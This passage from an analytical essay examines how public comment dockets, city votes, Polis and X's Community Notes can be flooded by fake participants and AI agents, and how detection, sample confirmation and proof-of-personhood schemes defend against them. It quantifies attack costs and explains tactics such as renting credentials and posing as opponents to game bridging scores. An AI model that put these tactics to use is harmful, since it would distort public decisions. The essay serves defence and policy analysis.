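Server records can show links between comments that aren't visible in the text. For example, 4,700 of the New Mexico comments came from 17 internet addresses. But honest people can share an address too, and an operator can pay to avoid such an obvious cluster. The Cambridge researchers report that companies selling phone verifications also reroute traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin.

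An agent's behavior on a page may be harder to disguise than its device or connection. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* found that device and connection checks have trouble detecting agents that run in a real browser, but that these agents still click too precisely and react at unnaturally even speeds. Roundtable sells bot detection, so it has an interest in this result, but Zhang and colleagues' tests on survey platforms also found typing rhythm to be one of the better signs. Assistive software may produce equally odd patterns, so a site that automatically blocks visitors who show them could shut out some disabled people.

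Coordination detection compares accounts with each other instead of judging each one alone. Imagine 20,000 accounts that each comment on five of an agency's 200 open dockets. If they chose at random, the chance that two given accounts would pick the same five is about 1 in 2.5 billion. There are about 200 million pairs of accounts, so even one identical pair would be unlikely, and random choice would almost never produce a group of 500 accounts with the same five dockets.

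However, a bloc found this way could easily be real people on a mailing list, such as members of an environmental group who respond to every alert. The method finds blocs of any kind, so someone then has to check whether the members are real. It also needs records of past activity. Review sites and DAOs have years of records for many accounts, but most people who comment on a regulation may never do so again.

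### Asking people to confirm

The most direct way to check a name on a comment is to ask the person it belongs to whether they submitted it. Emailing a confirmation link to every commenter is cheap and protects people whose real email addresses an impostor has used. It does little against an operator who supplies addresses they control, because an agent can open the message and click the link. Staff should find contact details independently, from a source such as a phone directory or an electoral register, instead of relying on those in the comment.

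Agencies can contact a random sample of the people named on a docket instead of everyone. If 10% of the names are false, a sample of 50 will include at least one false name 99.5% of the time. A sample of 300 would estimate the share to within about 3.4 percentage points. At ten minutes per person, contacting 300 people takes 50 hours of staff time, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 20,000 people on the docket.

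These figures assume that everybody answers. In Los Angeles, only five of the 172 people the air district contacted answered. If 60% of a sample answer and 5% of those deny sending a comment, the actual share of false names could be from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the people who didn't answer are genuine. Contacting a few people persistently is therefore better than contacting many people once. Agencies also need to leave time to do this before the decision.

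Contacting people to confirm that they took part is unusually fair to honest participants, as long as officials do not treat silence as a denial. Many people ignore calls from strangers, some have moved, and residents who are not citizens may not be on any electoral register. People who comment under an alias have good reasons not to answer. The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect someone who was paid to say yes, or an invented person whose phone is answered by an AI agent.

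### Cheap attacks and funded ones

A price per account matters most to an operator who wants millions of accounts and has little money. The student who submitted 7.7 million comments on net neutrality would have needed about $2 million for American phone verification codes at 26 cents each. The broadband industry, which spent $4.2 million at roughly 50 cents per fake comment, could still have bought about 5.5 million comments if each had also required a phone code.

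| Defence | Against a cheap attack | Against a funded attack | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing work | Slows it slightly | Almost no effect | People with old devices |
| Refundable deposit | Stops a large one | Works only if the site finds the fakes | People without spare money |
| Phone code | Limits its size | Adds a modest cost | People without their own phone, or with reason to fear being traced |
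| CAPTCHA | Stops simple scripts | Adds a cent or two per account | Some disabled people |
| Social graph | Strong while fakes have few real friends | Weak if agents befriend many people | Newcomers and people with few friends |
| Duplicate matching | Finds copied text | Misses varied text | Nobody, if officials only group comments |
| AI-text detector | Finds much machine-written text | Misses human-written forgeries | People who write with AI |
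| Timing and network signals | Finds careless automation | Finds some of it | People who share a connection or use assistive software |
| Confirmation of a sample | Finds stolen and invented names | Finds stolen names, but can miss paid or well-supported false ones | Nobody, unless silence counts as denial |

The cost of faking participants protects small institutions least. 300 objections would probably get a small regional board's attention, and an operator could buy 300 American phone verification codes and 300 solved CAPTCHAs for $84. But a board with 300 comments can telephone most of the people who supposedly sent them.

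A large agency facing a funded operator would probably do best to combine methods. It could use duplicates and server records to find suspicious groups, then contact a random sample from each group and from the rest of the docket. That would expose most campaigns that rely on stolen names. An operator who can maintain thousands of invented people, each with a phone that a person or a program answers, would still escape detection. To stop that operator, the agency would need an authority that already knows who exists, or a credential that each person can obtain only once.

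## Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a human who has no other account in the same system. An electoral register prevents double voting because officials know who is on it. Proof of personhood is meant to impose the same limit without identifying anyone.

An institution that treats each account as one person's opinion makes four assumptions about its credential:

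1. The holder is human.
2. The holder has only one credential.
3. The holder is the person using it now.
4. The holder is making the choice.

Suppose a city issues credentials for an online vote on a bike lane. The system could be abused in at least four ways without anything looking wrong in the city's records. An AI agent could obtain a credential with a faked video, a resident could enrol under two names, a student could enrol honestly and then sell the login, or the student could keep the login but vote as a property developer pays them to.

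Designers of proof-of-personhood systems have worked mostly on giving each human exactly one credential, but the best-documented failure happened after enrolment, when other people took control of credentials that real humans had earned.

### From pseudonym parties to personhood credentials

A person cannot be in two places at once. In 2008, Bryan Ford and a co-author, Strauss, based "pseudonym parties" on this fact. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) describes how one would work. People gather in an enclosed space, the organisers close the entrances at a fixed time, and each person receives one anonymous digital token on the way out. Nobody shows identification, and people may wear masks. The organisers then publish the list of tokens, so anyone who watched or filmed the event can compare the number of tokens with the number of people there. The tokens expire at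 the next party.

In 2017, *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, added a way to use the tokens online without revealing whose they are. At the parties it describes, each attendee goes past every organiser in turn. The organisers record a code from the attendee, stamp them with ink and send them to a second room from which they cannot return. Attendees need to trust only one of the organisers and one of the organisers' servers. The tokens were intended for a digital currency in which everyone would have an equal chance of creating new coins.

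Parties in different cities have to close their doors at the same moment, or someone could attend two. Because noon in one place is 3 a.m. in another, Ford suggests varying the hour or dividing the world into three zones, although zones would let some people near the borders get two tokens. Organisers might also invent a party and fake the video, so Ford would send secret witnesses, chosen by lottery, from one city to another. These answers are sensible, but few agencies would organise all this to collect comments on a rule.

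*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital tokens that prove their holder is a distinct human without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites that accept it can trace its use, even if they cooperate. A government could, for example, issue credentials to people with tax numbers. The approach relies on Adler and colleagues' view that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography. The paper suggests that governments promote the credentials in public comment processes.

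Some proposals for personhood credentials call for several competing issuers, so that none can shut a person out of the internet. But this lets one person hold several credentials. If a website accepts five issuers, and 1% of its users enrol with all five while everyone else enrols with one, that 1% can cast almost 5% of the votes. A discussion forum could tolerate this, but a city holding a close vote would do better to accept only one issuer.

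### An anonymous vote, step by step

Suppose 50,000 residents, including Ana, have enrolled for the bike-lane vote. Borge and colleagues use a linkable ring signature, which lets a member of a group sign something without revealing which member signed. With a standard version of this signature, the vote works as follows.

Ana's phone picks a secret number x and computes a public key, y = g^x, where g is a number that everyone knows. The phone uses a form of arithmetic in which computing y from x is easy but recovering x from y is practically impossible. The city checks that Ana has not enrolled before and adds y to a public list of 50,000 keys. City staff may know which key is Ana's, but they never see x.

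To vote, Ana has to prove that she knows the secret behind one of the listed keys without showing which. This is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that it convinces the checker of a claim and reveals nothing else. With only one key on the list, the proof would take three messages:

- The phone picks a random number r and sends R = g^r.
- The city replies with a random challenge, c.
- The phone returns s = r + cx, and the city checks that g^s = R × y^c.

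Someone who does not know x can pass only by knowing c in advance, then choosing any s and working backwards to an R that fits. Ana's phone uses this trick for the other 49,999 keys by choosing their challenges itself. However, all 50,000 challenges must add up to a total calculated from every R and from the vote. The phone can therefore choose every challenge but one, and it needs a real secret to answer that one. The city can see that the phone held one of the secrets, but not which key it belonged to. Because the vote is part of the calculation, nobody can alter it afterwards.

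Nothing so far stops Ana from proving her membership twice. To prevent this, her phone must also send a one-time tag, T = h^x, where h is a number anyone can derive from the name of the vote. The proof covers the tag too, so Ana cannot make one up. The city stores T with her vote. If she tries to vote again, her phone must produce the same T, and the city rejects the second vote.

Each vote has a different h, so a person's tag changes from one vote to the next. Suppose the secret x is 7 and the tag is the remainder after dividing h^x by 23. If the bike-lane vote gives h = 2, then 2^7 = 128 and the tag is 13. If a library survey gives h = 3, then 3^7 = 2,187 and the tag is 2. Anyone could find a secret this small by trying every possibility, but real secrets have more than 70 digits. Without the secret, nobody can tell that the two tags came from the same person.

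The name used to calculate h determines what the organisers can link. Borge and colleagues use the website's address, which is enough to stop someone from opening two accounts. But if the city used only the address for every vote, all of Ana's votes would carry the same tag and together form a profile of her opinions. The city should also include the question in the name.

The cryptography does not hide Ana's internet address or browser settings, which Adler and colleagues warn can still identify people. It also cannot show that the 50,000 keys belong to 50,000 people, which depends entirely on enrolment. It is becoming easier to use, however. In September 2026, the identity project World released a free toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

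### Ways to enrol each person once

Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, ran an online version of the pseudonym party. Every one to three weeks, participants worldwide took a test at the same time, solving six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed a series of photos that told a sensible story in one order but not in another. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, report that bots failed to create accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. A few quick people may have passed the test for two accounts, or very rarely three, though this estimate is anecdotal. The bots' failure is weak evidence that the test would stop today's AI models, which are far better at interpreting images.

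Other projects ask people to vouch for each other. BrightID judges whether an account is genuine by its connections to people who say they know its owner. Proof of Humanity keeps a public registry to which people submit videos of themselves, and sends disputed entries to online arbitrators. The registry had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues.

Ford's main objection to vouching is that friends can confirm that a person exists but not that the person has only one account. A cheat could have colleagues vouch for one account and members of a choir vouch for another. Ford also thinks it is wrong to ask friends to certify that someone has no other account, because people have legitimate reasons to keep separate identities online.

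World, formerly Worldcoin, is a biometric project co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a new user downloads an app, finds one of the project's scanning devices, called Orbs, and submits to an iris scan and other checks. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* that the Orb photographs the user's face and irises to confirm that this is a new person before World issues a World ID.

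World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. TechSpot's midian182 later reported in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users* that World had reached 2% of its goal, or about 20 million people. That is large for a scheme of this kind, but only about one person in 400 worldwide. By October 2026, people in more than 150 countries could download World's identity app, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, but they still had to visit an Orb to get its "Proof of Human". Download counts therefore would not show how many people World has verified.

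Governments can base proof of personhood on documents that people already have. The European Union's digital identity wallet is an app for storing official credentials and sharing selected facts from them, such as the holder's age. Adler and colleagues list it among projects that try to disclose as little as possible. But a wallet that proves only that its holder is an adult does not limit how often the holder uses that proof, so the same adult could vote forty times. To prevent this, the wallet would also need a tag like Ana's, or the website would have to learn something that identifies the holder.

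Official documents do not perfectly ensure that each person has only one identity either. Ford notes that a fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one clerk to start a second identity. Even so, state records maintained for decades probably give a town council a better guarantee than any of the newer schemes.

| Scheme | Is the holder human? | Only one credential? | Is the holder using it now? | Is the holder making the choice? |
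|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym party | Yes, people see each other | Yes, if all parties close their doors together | Only at the party | Not shown, though a private booth helps |
| Idena | Yes, while AI fails the puzzles | Mostly | Only during each test | Not shown |
| BrightID | If the people vouching are honest | Weak evidence | Not shown | Not shown |
| Proof of Humanity | If the video is real | If someone spots duplicates | Not shown | Not shown |
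| World ID | Yes, unless someone fools the Orb | Yes, within the scanner's error rate | Only with an extra live check | Not shown |
| EU wallet | Yes, if the document is genuine | Only with a tag or an identifier | Depends on the phone's lock | Not shown |

### Biometric errors in large populations

To stop people from enrolling twice, World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, whereas a phone's fingerprint lock compares a finger with only one or a few stored prints. If p is the false-match rate, the probability that two different people match by mistake, and N people have enrolled, a newcomer wrongly matches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses a p of one in a billion.

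| People enrolled | Chance that a newcomer wrongly matches someone | False matches among all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 10 million | 1% | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 500 million |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 32 billion |

The last column grows with the square of the population, because N people form about N²/2 pairs. At ten million people, even a rate that sounds negligible would give officials 50,000 suspicious pairs to investigate. Turning away everyone who matched would exclude honest people.

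This calculation assumes that the false-match rate stays fixed, but an operator can make the test stricter as the database grows. Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* explains why this works unusually well for irises. Software converts each iris into 2,048 bits, and two scans count as a match if the share of differing bits is below a threshold. Between different eyes, about half the bits differ, and a much smaller share is extremely rare. In a US government test with 1.2 trillion comparisons, a 30% threshold gave one false match in 2 billion, and a 28% threshold gave one in 40 billion.

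If a match requires both eyes to pass at 29%, the expected false match rate falls to about 1 in 10^20. Comparing eight billion people with one another would then produce about 0.3 false matches. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* adds that the standard iris software automatically tightens its threshold as the database grows.

Ford is more pessimistic than Daugman. Ford gives an error rate of 1 in 100,000, at which each newcomer to India's biometric register of a billion people would falsely match 10,000 others on a single iris. Daugman's figures give nearly the same error rate at a lenient threshold of 35%, so the two disagree less than it seems. India, however, compares both irises and ten fingerprints.

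A stricter threshold makes the scanner more likely to miss someone who has already enrolled, and that person can then get a second credential. The effect is small for honest scans. Daugman reports that operators can make false matches at least 10,000 times rarer while less than doubling the rate of missed matches. But a cheat may disguise their eyes. If the system flags a duplicate only when both eyes match, disguising one is enough, and Ford notes that hackers have fooled scanners with patterned contact lenses. Chance errors therefore do not rule out a worldwide iris register, but Daugman's statistics do not show how it would cope with deliberate fraud. In its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, World itself expects that "determined actors" may spoof or compromise the Orb.

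### Hidden pools in Idena

Idena set out to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the network's rewards. It tried to stop people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings and revoking the account's status if anyone withdrew them. A buyer risked the seller taking the payment and then emptying the account. The buyer would also have to pass the next test a few weeks later.

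None of this prevented renting, in which an operator paid someone to come back for every test but kept the account's private key, the secret that controls it. As the network grew past 6,000 accounts, its developers noticed groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment. In December 2020, a Russian operator told them of finding more than 500 people willing to take the tests for pay. Some operators gave participants modified software that hid the keys from them.

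In March 2021, Idena let accounts join a pool officially. This made pools visible, as intended, but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 largest pools and found signs in all of them that operators held the participants' keys. Payments between pools suggested that 23 entities ran all 31. By May 2022, these entities controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

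The median reward for a test period was $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that the work took about 15 minutes, worth around 18 cents at the median wage in Indonesia, where one operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. The operator could pay participants well by local standards and keep most of the money. An Egyptian operator posted a video showing children taking part.

The evidence that operators controlled the keys is good, because independent people would be unlikely to make identical transfers at the same second. The evidence that participants were "puppets" who did not understand the arrangement is much weaker. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that informed customers would have left a trail of advertisements and complaints, but people content with a few dollars might have kept quiet even if they understood it. Two of the three researchers, including a founder of Idena, held Idena tokens,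 so they had little to gain from publishing an unflattering account.

The pools did not take over Idena's votes because the 2021 rules gave each pool only one vote. By May 2022, the large pools had 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of the voting power. If an institution had instead given every verified account a vote, it would have recorded thousands of real, distinct people, but 23 operators would have controlled at least 40% of the votes.

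### What a rented credential costs

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can unlock many accounts. People would verify themselves and then hand their accounts to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots. Strict limits per credential make farming less profitable because each person hired then provides only one vote. The issuer can also require people to verify themselves again at regular intervals.

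Suppose an operator wants 20,000 credentials and pays people 18 cents each time they verify themselves. One round costs $3,600, less than the same number of American phone codes. Requiring verification every two weeks would raise the operator's cost to about $94,000 a year, but every honest user would also spend six and a half hours a year on tests. The operator must also find 20,000 people, which is probably a greater obstacle than the cost. A script can buy phone codes overnight, but a recruiter has to reach thousands of people, any of whom might talk to a reporter. If a city accepted only its own residents, the operator would also have to pay local prices.

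Renting is harder to prevent when the voter is willing. Ana's one-time tag even lets a buyer check how she voted. If the city publishes the votes with their tags so that anyone can recount them, Ana can show the buyer her secret, and the buyer can recompute her tag and find her vote.

Ford's remedy is a private booth at the pseudonym party. Attendees leave their phones outside, and a machine in the booth prints one real token and several fake ones, which only the attendee can tell apart. Attendees can sell a fake token and vote with the real one, so buyers have no reason to pay. The number of fakes would have to vary, or a buyer could demand the complete set. The booth might have protected Idena's participants if they had understood what the tokens were for, but someone who did not care could still hand over all of their tokens. Ford described the design as a work in progress, and it gives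 up much of the convenience of voting from home.

### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, so a scheme based on passports would exclude them. Fingerprint schemes can exclude manual workers whose prints have worn away, and shift workers and prisoners may be unable to attend a pseudonym party. Until 2023, Idena held its simultaneous online tests at 13:30 UTC, which is before dawn in California for part of the year.

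Adler and colleagues reply that people could choose among several kinds of issuer, and that websites could require credentials only for extra features, not basic access. Someone without identity documents, for instance, might use an Orb. This is a good answer if institutions accept the alternatives. A public agency could also read comments from people without a credential and exclude them only from any headcount it reports.

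The concern about surveillance is strongest for biometrics, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that World kept a code derived from each iris and stored the image only with the user's consent. That reduces the harm of a leak, but any system that checks newcomers against earlier users must keep some data for the comparison. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have restricted World's data collection under local law and later lifted some of the restrictions. A dishonest website could also use the credential as a pretext for collecting personal data, for example by telling visitors to upload a passport to "renew" it.

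Issuers might abuse their position in two ways. They can refuse to issue credentials, as a hostile government could do to dissidents. They can also create credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy protections make this fraud harder to detect. If the issuer in Ana's city secretly added 5,000 keys of its own, votes cast with those keys would look exactly like everyone else's. A pseudonym party makes such fraud easier to detect, because anyone can compare the published list with the crowd. Other issuers need outside auditors to check enrolment records, so somebody has to keep those records.

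Financial interests make it harder to judge whom to trust. World has its own cryptocurrency, and in October 2026 it launched a service that lets people on Zoom calls prove they are not deepfakes. Torpey found that some of the first financial firms to try the service, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's tokens, so their use of it is weak evidence of demand. World also offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a scan. The personhood credentials paper states that it does not endorse World ID, though two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI.

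### Credentials for AI agents

Adler and colleagues propose that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. A website would learn that a real person stands behind an agent, but not who that person is. It could also tell when ten agents belong to the same person. If one of them broke the rules, the website could suspend that person's right to send others. This would be very useful against a bloc run by one operator, because a thousand agents with one owner would share one tag and count once.

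Companies are starting to build such systems. EconoTimes reports that World has outlined possible checks for agents acting on a person's behalf. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new tools for banks combine cryptographic credentials and agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. A bank mainly needs to know that its customer authorised a payment, but an institution measuring opinion needs to know more, because a person can authorise an agent without having any view on the question it votes on.

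Suppose Ana lends her credential to an agent and tells it to vote in all city polls as she would. The agent votes on forty questions in a year. The city can be confident that at most one vote per question came from Ana's credential, but she may not have heard of most of the questions. If 30,000 residents do the same, the city will report a turnout of 30,000 verified humans, when it has only counted the people who lent their credentials to an agent.

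The city could ask for a live face check with every vote. This would show that Ana was holding the phone and make a rented credential much less convenient to use, but it would not show that she had done more than approve the agent's suggestion. The human check in the federal comment bill has the same limitation.

A more modest option is to record how each vote was made. The phone could mark whether Ana confirmed a vote herself or her agent cast it under a standing instruction, and the city could publish the two totals separately. The labels' accuracy would depend partly on residents' honesty, since Adler and colleagues expect websites to have trouble detecting users who secretly hand over their accounts. But a resident who is allowed to use an agent openly has less reason to hide it. If the two totals showed opposite results, officials would know they needed to ask residents directly.

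## Procedures that give less weight to numbers

Every identity check lets some false participants through, and most also turn away real people. Some reformers would therefore put less effort into checking participants and more into limiting what extra submissions can achieve. If a thousand extra accounts bring no extra influence, an operator has no reason to create them, and officials do not need to know who owns each one. Institutions can reduce the weight of numbers by judging comments on their arguments, choosing participants by lot, or looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

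### Reading for arguments

The Administrative Conference's 2021 recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments tend to give less weight to numbers. An agency can group duplicates, invite joint letters, and post one example of identical comments as long as its reported total includes every copy, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. If it relies on a falsely attributed comment, it should note this in the docket. The Conference also wanted agencies to tell the public which kinds of comment would help them most.

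It did not settle whether mass comments are worth having. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), by a Conference attorney, reports that some participants wanted to discourage mass campaigns. Others thought campaigns could reveal public values or how well people would comply with a rule. Some saw a use for bots, which could find broken links and wrong legal citations in a draft.

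The EPA follows much of this advice. It states how many copies of each mass letter it received and tells commenters that one well-supported comment often helps more than a thousand form letters. But the count still gives an operator a number to show reporters.

Some evidence suggests that submitting copies of a comment does not make an agency more likely to respond to it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies with the agencies' published responses. About 18% of comments matched a response, compared with 27–87% of groups of near-identical comments, depending on the agency. If copies made a response more likely, the percentage for comments should be higher than the percentage for groups, because larger groups contain more comments. But the Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of the comments, so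 the 18% mostly reflects one unusual agency.

### AI that sorts comments

Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI to analyse comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The EPA says AI may sort and summarise comments but people draft the replies. However, the National Law Review reports that one EPA regional office has listed a pilot in which AI drafts responses.

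Sorting comments into "for" and "against" still gives weight to numbers, because it produces a tally that an agent bloc can inflate. Sorting by argument is more useful, but AI models do it much less consistently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models identified support or opposition correctly 91–96% of the time. All four agreed on the main argument in only 1.4% of comments when they chose their own labels, and in 29.9% when they used a list of 17 categories from human experts.

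Models can disagree about a comment's theme without any of them being wrong, since a comment about rural shops may concern both nutrition and access. But the themes an official sees would depend on which model the agency used. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree.

Officials could also misuse these tools. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the civil rights lawyer Jonathan Walter recalls that government staff had ChatGPT judge humanities grants in fewer than 120 characters each. Walter warns that officials could just as easily tell an AI to ignore every comment that mentions race. Nobody has reported such a case, but an agency could reassure people by publishing the instructions it gives its models.

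### Too many different arguments

Grouping comments by argument works against an operator who rewords one objection 5,000 times, but not against one who asks a model for 5,000 different objections, each citing a statistic or a court case. At half an hour each, checking them would take a specialist 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The agency could answer weak objections briefly, but it would first have to identify them.

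AI could help read the comments, but Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that an agency may be unable to verify a summary of thousands of comments without reading them all. Ascher's suggestions include testing the AI on old dockets that staff have already analysed. This would catch ordinary omissions, but it would be a weaker test of how the AI handles comments designed to mislead it, because old dockets contain few of those.

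Spangher and colleagues also asked models how proposed rules should change. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points from real commenters. Overall, the models' feedback was more general than the commenters', with fewer citations and less personal experience. This is another reason to ask commenters for first-hand facts, although an operator could give the model real documents to use.

### Drawing participants by lot

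A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary residents, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Probability polls also select people at random, but they usually ask for an immediate opinion.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically hold two lotteries. They send invitations to random addresses, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. For Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, organisers wrote to 30,000 households. People in about 6% of them volunteered, and the organisers chose 110 of the volunteers as members.

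As with probability polls, running more agents does not improve an operator's chances of selection. An organised campaign can still win more than its share of seats, because most people who are invited decline. Suppose a campaign's supporters are 1% of the population and always accept, while only 6% of everyone else accepts. Of 30,000 invitations, 300 would reach supporters. They would make up about 14% of the volunteers and could expect 16 of the 110 seats. An assembly's organisers can limit this by also matching members to the public's opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change. Organisers must also trust the recruiters. In 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly dropped seven members after discovering that a recruiter had not chosen them at random.

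Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or £4,700 per member. The agencies in Spangher and colleagues' data issued about 2,240 final rules a year. Holding a similar assembly for each rule would cost more than £1 billion a year, so the method suits only a few major questions.

The best-known example of influence is also Irish. In 2017, the Assembly's 99 ordinary members recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The Assembly helped put the question on the ballot, but opinion had been shifting for years, so nobody can tell how many votes it changed. An assembly protects a decision from blocs only if politicians act on its recommendations. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

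The main drawback of a randomly drawn assembly is that not everyone can speak. An engineer who knows that a required valve will fail has almost no chance of being selected. American law gives interested people the right to comment on most proposed federal rules, so an agency could add an assembly but generally could not replace the comment period with one. Ireland combined an assembly with open comment. Its Citizens' Assembly accepted more than 12,000 public submissions on abortion, but only the members voted, so a false submission could not add a vote.

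The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards a People-centered Regulatory Democracy* (2026) proposes a related division of labour for federal rules. Agencies would plan public engagement separately for each rule, seek democratic and technical expertise at different stages, and publish what effect the engagement had.

### Agreement across groups in Polis

Polis is an online consultation tool that Taiwan used in 2015 when it was deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support in every group.

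One of its measures scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 80% of A and 20% of B agree with a statement, it has 740 supporters and a score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with has only 600 supporters but scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it ranks higher.

If an operator adds 9,000 accounts that vote like group A and support the first statement, the statement's score cannot rise above 0.20 while only 20% of group B agrees. But adding 300 accounts that support the statement and otherwise vote like group B would raise agreement in B to 320 out of 400, or 80%, and the score to 0.64. If those 300 accounts instead voted against the second statement, B's agreement with it would fall from 60% to 15% and its score to 0.09. The operator would have to study group B's votes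 first, but AI agents could do that quickly.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, on the social network X, adds context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X used a simple majority rule until February 28, 2022, and then switched to a method based on agreement between opponents. Meta uses a similar method.

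Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model. It scores "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general mean, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's own quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, so a rater's viewpoint is a number that summarises their past ratings. X generally shows a note only if i_n exceeds 0.40.

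Suppose 100 raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and like a note, while 100 have a viewpoint of −0.5 and dislike it. Take μ as 0.17 and every rater's generosity as zero. The best fit then has to satisfy two equations:

- 1 = 0.17 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n
- 0 = 0.17 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n

Adding them gives i_n = 0.33, so X does not show the note. A thousand more supporters with the same viewpoint would change neither equation, because the viewpoint match already explains their ratings. The real calculation also pulls every term towards zero, which this example leaves out.

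| Raters at +0.5 who like the note | Raters at −0.5 who like the note | "Helpful" share | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1,100 of 1,100 | 0 of 100 | 92% | 0.33 |
| 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 65% | 0.48 |
| 100 of 100 | 50 of 150, all 50 fake | 60% | 0.50 |

In the last row, 50 fake accounts posing as opponents achieve what a thousand open supporters could not. X also makes posing easier by using a single viewpoint number per rater, so an operator has to imitate only one political divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) attributes the use of a single number to a concern about overfitting.

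### Tests of manipulation

Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack with X's published data. They trained a model to predict a note's viewpoint and quality from its text, then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint. The accounts' viewpoint scores ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4. With these accounts, fewer than ten ratings per note would have lifted 7.0% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes more extreme accounts than the simulation produced.

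They put the cost at about $30.50 per note, mainly for ten phone plans. This seems to leave out the cost of building the rating histories, which would add $50 at their price of five cents per rating, although an AI agent might build them for much less.

The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate together and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. In response to the research, it added a second score based only on ratings it has solicited from contributors, and it holds back a note if the two scores differ too much. An operator can choose which notes to rate but not which accounts X asks. If X asked 1% of accounts, the attack would need a hundred times as many accounts and cost about $3,000 per note. Adding random selection to an open count is a strong defence in principle, but the hundredfold figure comes from a cost model,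 and four of the seven authors work on Community Notes.

Coordinated raters may find it easier to block agreement than to fake it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which they could suppress nearly all the helpful notes with one political slant if they made up 5–20% of all raters. In the simulations, 5% was enough when honest raters were already polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. X had about 1.15 million raters in the paper's data, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 accounts, whose phone plans would cost $173,000 a month. An operator could probably suppress notes on a single topic with far fewer accounts.

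Requiring agreement has drawbacks even when nobody manipulates the process. In Selvam and colleagues' data, only 7.9% of notes had reached "helpful" status. A public body that used such a rule might favour bland proposals and overlook a minority's justified complaint because the majority did not share it.

### AI note writers

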